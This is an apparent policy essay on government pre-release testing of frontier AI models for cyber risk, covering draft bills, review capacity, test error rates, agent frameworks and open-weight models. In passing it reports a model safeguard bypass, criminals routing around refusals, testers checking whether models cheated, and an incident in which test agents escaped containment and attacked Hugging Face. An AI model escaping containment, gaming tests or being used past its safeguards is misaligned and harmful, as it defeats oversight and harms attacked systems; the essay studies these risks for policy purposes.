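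Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. This threshold fits the strong claim about very large attacks better than the weak one. If 50,000 small firms each lost $30,000 to criminals using the same model, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold, so a judge would have to decide whether to add the losses together.

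Any of these bills that doesn't pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump will still be president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Organisations should plan on testing remaining formally voluntary well into 2027.

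### Whether new models give attackers much that they lacked

There is good evidence that one model can be far more dangerous than the last. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Anyone who saw both results before Astra's release would have known about an important change in capability.

There is less evidence that ordinary criminals gain as much from such a jump. Most can still get in through phishing or known flaws, and the operator behind the card thefts that Gambit traced used cheap Chinese models to scan and break in. A test therefore has to measure what a new model adds to what attackers can already get. In June there was no agreed way to do that. The government's restriction followed a report that Anthropic's safeguards could be bypassed, and Anthropic replied that the software flaws involved were simple and that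 other public models could find them without a bypass. It has since proposed a scale for rating bypasses, on which a bypass scores zero if a publicly available tool can achieve the same result. Government testers could apply this principle to whole models by giving a new model and the best ones already on the market the same tests and reporting the difference.

Developers may also gain from the alarm. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that companies with enormous costs to finance mix news of small improvements with announcements of how dangerous their models are. A developer's warning is therefore weak evidence that a model helps attackers much, but that is a reason to have someone else test it. Developers don't always have an interest in exaggerating the danger, however. Anthropic spent June arguing that the government had overrated it.

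Anthropic's draft doesn't fit well with the related suspicion that large developers want rules only they can afford. According to Baker Botts, its underlying framework would exempt any company with yearly AI revenue of up to $500 million and an AI research budget of up to $1 billion, so the rules wouldn't apply to small rivals. But the draft would also override some state laws and stop every federal agency except the Commerce Department from acting to suspend a model, which would be very valuable to Anthropic after June.

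### Whether testers could find the danger in a month

Critics say that governments lack the staff and computing power to test leading models properly. Computing power is probably the smaller problem. A run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took about 43 hours and cost $429, so ten attempts on each of 50 different networks would cost about $215,000 and could run at the same time. But staff would have to build the 50 networks, which few people can do, and read the records of the runs for signs that the model had cheated.

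Funding for government testing is uncertain. In June, Congress had still not formally authorised CAISI, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that a draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for it. The executive order relies on existing budgets, and the agencies' roles are unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

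A staff shortage would matter most under the American AI Security Act, because a model can go on sale unreviewed after waiting 60 days. Suppose the NSA can finish two reviews a month and developers submit three models. The queue grows by one model a month, and after about four months new submissions start to reach the 60-day limit. From then on, one model in three gets no completed review. Three a month is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic released that many on a single day in September. The NSA could reduce the problem by reviewing the most capable models first.

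Testers will also make mistakes. Suppose one new model in ten would greatly help attackers, and the tests catch 80% of those but wrongly flag 10% of the others. Out of 100 models, the testers would flag 17, only eight of them dangerous, and miss two dangerous ones. With error rates like these, a bad result justifies investigating further and releasing the model in stages, but is weak grounds for a ban.

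#### Testing a model without the attacker's framework

Capability also depends on the agent framework around the model, as the experiment with nine software bugs showed. Riegler and colleagues cite a larger comparison in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of a benchmark's tasks, depending on the framework. AgentFlow, a system that improves its own framework, used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. This took 192 processors a week, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which a well-funded gang could afford.

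Testers can partly meet this objection by using the best frameworks they know of and giving the model plenty of time. But they can't use frameworks that don't exist yet. A review completed in May 2026 could not have covered what a model would do inside ARTEX, which came out that July. CAISI's agreements allow it to test again after release, and it would make sense to do so whenever a much better framework appears. The American AI Security Act's second trigger is a substantial modification, and someone else's new framework may not count as one.

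Riegler and colleagues want whoever assembles and controls a system to have a duty to assess it. This would work for a company that sells a security-testing product. It would be harder to enforce against someone like ARTEX's developer, who released the code under a pseudonym, and the criminals who adapt such code won't assess anything. Riegler and colleagues themselves consider limits on access to models necessary but insufficient.

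### What a government can add

Developers already test their own models, so government testing is worthwhile only if it adds something. Intelligence agencies know more than developers do about what hostile states are trying to do and where they get stuck. They may also know of weaknesses in power or water systems that nobody should describe to an AI company. A government can also compare rival developers' models on the same private tests, which the developers can't do. These advantages are real, but outsiders can't easily measure them because the knowledge is secret.

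Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to an exception in research centres such as MITRE's and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work for the Defense Department in secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation proposes that these centres act as independent assessors while government agencies make the final decision.

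One argument for more openness is that the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. But publishing the tests would let developers train their models to do well or badly on them, and would show attackers which methods worked. The government could keep the tests secret and still publish how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and what kind of change it asked for. AISI, for example, publishes scores and descriptions of its ranges without releasing the ranges. Secrecy would be a bigger problem under a law that let the government block models, because a developer that went to court would need to challenge the evidence, and a judge would need to see it.

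The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It uses software flaws for spying, and the exploit behind WannaCry leaked from it. While testing a powerful new model, it may find software flaws that it would prefer to keep secret. The NSA is one of the agencies behind the order's clearinghouse for flaws, but the order doesn't require it to pass on the flaws it finds while testing models. Congress could add that requirement to any bill without revealing how the tests work.

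Finally, the Congressional Research Service warns that a government office is an attractive target for spies if it holds details of several developers' models and versions without safeguards. The order asks for protections against hackers and disloyal staff. Testers can reduce the risk further by running the models on the developers' computers.

### What a bad result can change

A developer that gets a bad result can strengthen the safeguards, give the model only to defenders for a while, or hold it back. Anthropic chose the second option on its own when it limited Mythos Preview in April. In the clearest public case of a government test changing a decision, CAISI's testing in June led the government to lift a restriction. Supporters of early testing could make more of that case, because if CAISI had tested the same safeguards to the government's satisfaction before the release, Anthropic's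 customers might not have lost the models for about three weeks. But Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI, so an agreement alone doesn't prevent such a crisis.

#### The price of delay

Delaying a release by a month costs the developer sales and keeps a useful model from everyone else, including defenders. Suppose the delay costs $300 million, one model in 20 is dangerous, and the warning prevents $2 billion of damage when a model is dangerous. The average benefit is then $100 million per model, so holding every model for a month isn't worth it. If a quick screening selects one model in five for the full month, the average cost falls to $60 million and testing is worthwhile, though not quite if the warning prevents only $1 billion of damage. These figures are invented, but they show why the order's idea of reviewing only models above a threshold is sensible, and why the review should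 run alongside the developer's own final tests wherever possible.

Thirty days is also short for repairs. PHP's developers needed 71 days from the report to the published fix. Even if testers had reported those flaws on the first day of a review, the fix would have come 41 days after a 30-day review ended and 11 days after a 60-day one. Owners can protect their systems in other ways within a month, such as by taking exposed ones off the internet or putting a filter in front of them, but somebody has to warn them, and the warning can leak. The period that trusted partners get may therefore matter more than the length of the government's review, and lawmakers could set a minimum for that period.

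### Attacks that begin before release

A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from agents in OpenAI's own tests, nearly all of them running on an experimental model. Supporters of such reviews often cite the attack anyway. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* presented Gottheimer's bill alongside the attack and Amodei's warning about a swarm, although the swarm could also begin inside a developer's tests.

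Woodward and Rogoyski say lawmakers concentrate on the terms of release and neglect how companies contain the models they are running, and it was containment that failed in July. Even a bill written in response to the attack might not cover a repeat. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. The July breach happened during structured testing and involved a system that was not offered to third parties.

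The best reply is to start the examination earlier. CAISI has already evaluated unreleased models, so a government could ask for access before a developer runs thousands of agents in hacking tests. The examiners would also have to check the test environment, for instance by trying to send a message from one supposedly isolated agent to another. That is closer to a safety inspection than to a test of a model's abilities, and evaluators or auditors who work inside the company are better placed to do it. Anthropic's draft bill would require registered evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. That might have been soon enough to limit the July attack, which lasted several days, if the evaluators had noticed the messages at the beginning.

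### When open-weight models catch up

Leading open-weight models reach similar hacking abilities about four to seven months after closed ones, and no American review can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 four days before its developer's planned deadline for releasing the weights, and they had no power to delay the release. Gottheimer's other bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices but would not stop criminals from downloading them.

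So testing can't keep a capability away from attackers permanently, but it can give defenders a few months' warning. Suppose slow-moving organisations patch half of their remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days, and an open model that can exploit those flaws is released four months after the closed one. If patching starts when the closed model goes on sale, 25% of the systems are still exposed when the open model is released. If a pre-release test lets patching start a month earlier, about 18% are. The extra month is useful, though most of the benefit comes from the four months that the organisations would have had without the test. It doesn't help if they wait for the first attacks before they start patching.

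The same test can therefore be worth much more in a country that has prepared to act on the results. American preparations look modest. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators want to give CISA, the agency that helps infrastructure operators defend themselves, about $2.68 billion for 2027, 3% more than in 2026.

The argument for testing is stronger for open-weight models that American companies publish than for any closed model. A developer can repair a closed model's safeguards after release or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June, but a company can't take back weights it has published. A month's delay is therefore easier to justify for an open-weight model. The benefit is still limited if a foreign model with the same abilities is already available, so testers should check for one first.

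### Which attacks testing would help with

The five scenarios for a very large attack differ in how much a review before release could do.

| Scenario | Help from testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass exploitation of one widely used program | Most | Testers and trusted partners can use the new model to find and repair flaws in that program first |
| Malicious software that adapts to each network | Some | Testers can measure in a closed range how well a model spreads, but the attacker would probably use an open-weight model, perhaps a foreign one |
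| Criminals robbing many small victims | A little | Better safeguards on new models push criminals towards older or cheaper ones, which are often good enough |
| A state holding access for use in a crisis | A little | A capable state can use its own models, though early access could help operators search for intruders |
| Agents that attack without anyone ordering it | Almost none before release | The attack can start during development, so the remedy is to inspect how developers contain their agents |

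Testing before release is also limited against mass exploitation, because it helps only when the attack depends on an undiscovered flaw. The attackers who entered hundreds of ConnectWise customers' systems used stolen credentials, and no test of a model would have revealed that those credentials were at risk.

Safeguards do give small victims some protection, since refusals pushed the card thief Gambit traced to switch to an older Anthropic model. Testing could make such refusals more reliable, which would make attacks harder for criminals as long as the older models are noticeably worse. But a government mainly worried about small victims would probably protect more people by paying for shared monitoring and faster patching.

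A government that worries most about hostile states can't review their secret models, but it can test the best domestic models to get a rough idea of what those states may soon be able to do. It can then decide which water plants and hospitals to search for intruders first. Testing for this purpose doesn't require the power to block a release, and the voluntary agreements already give the government much of the access it needs.
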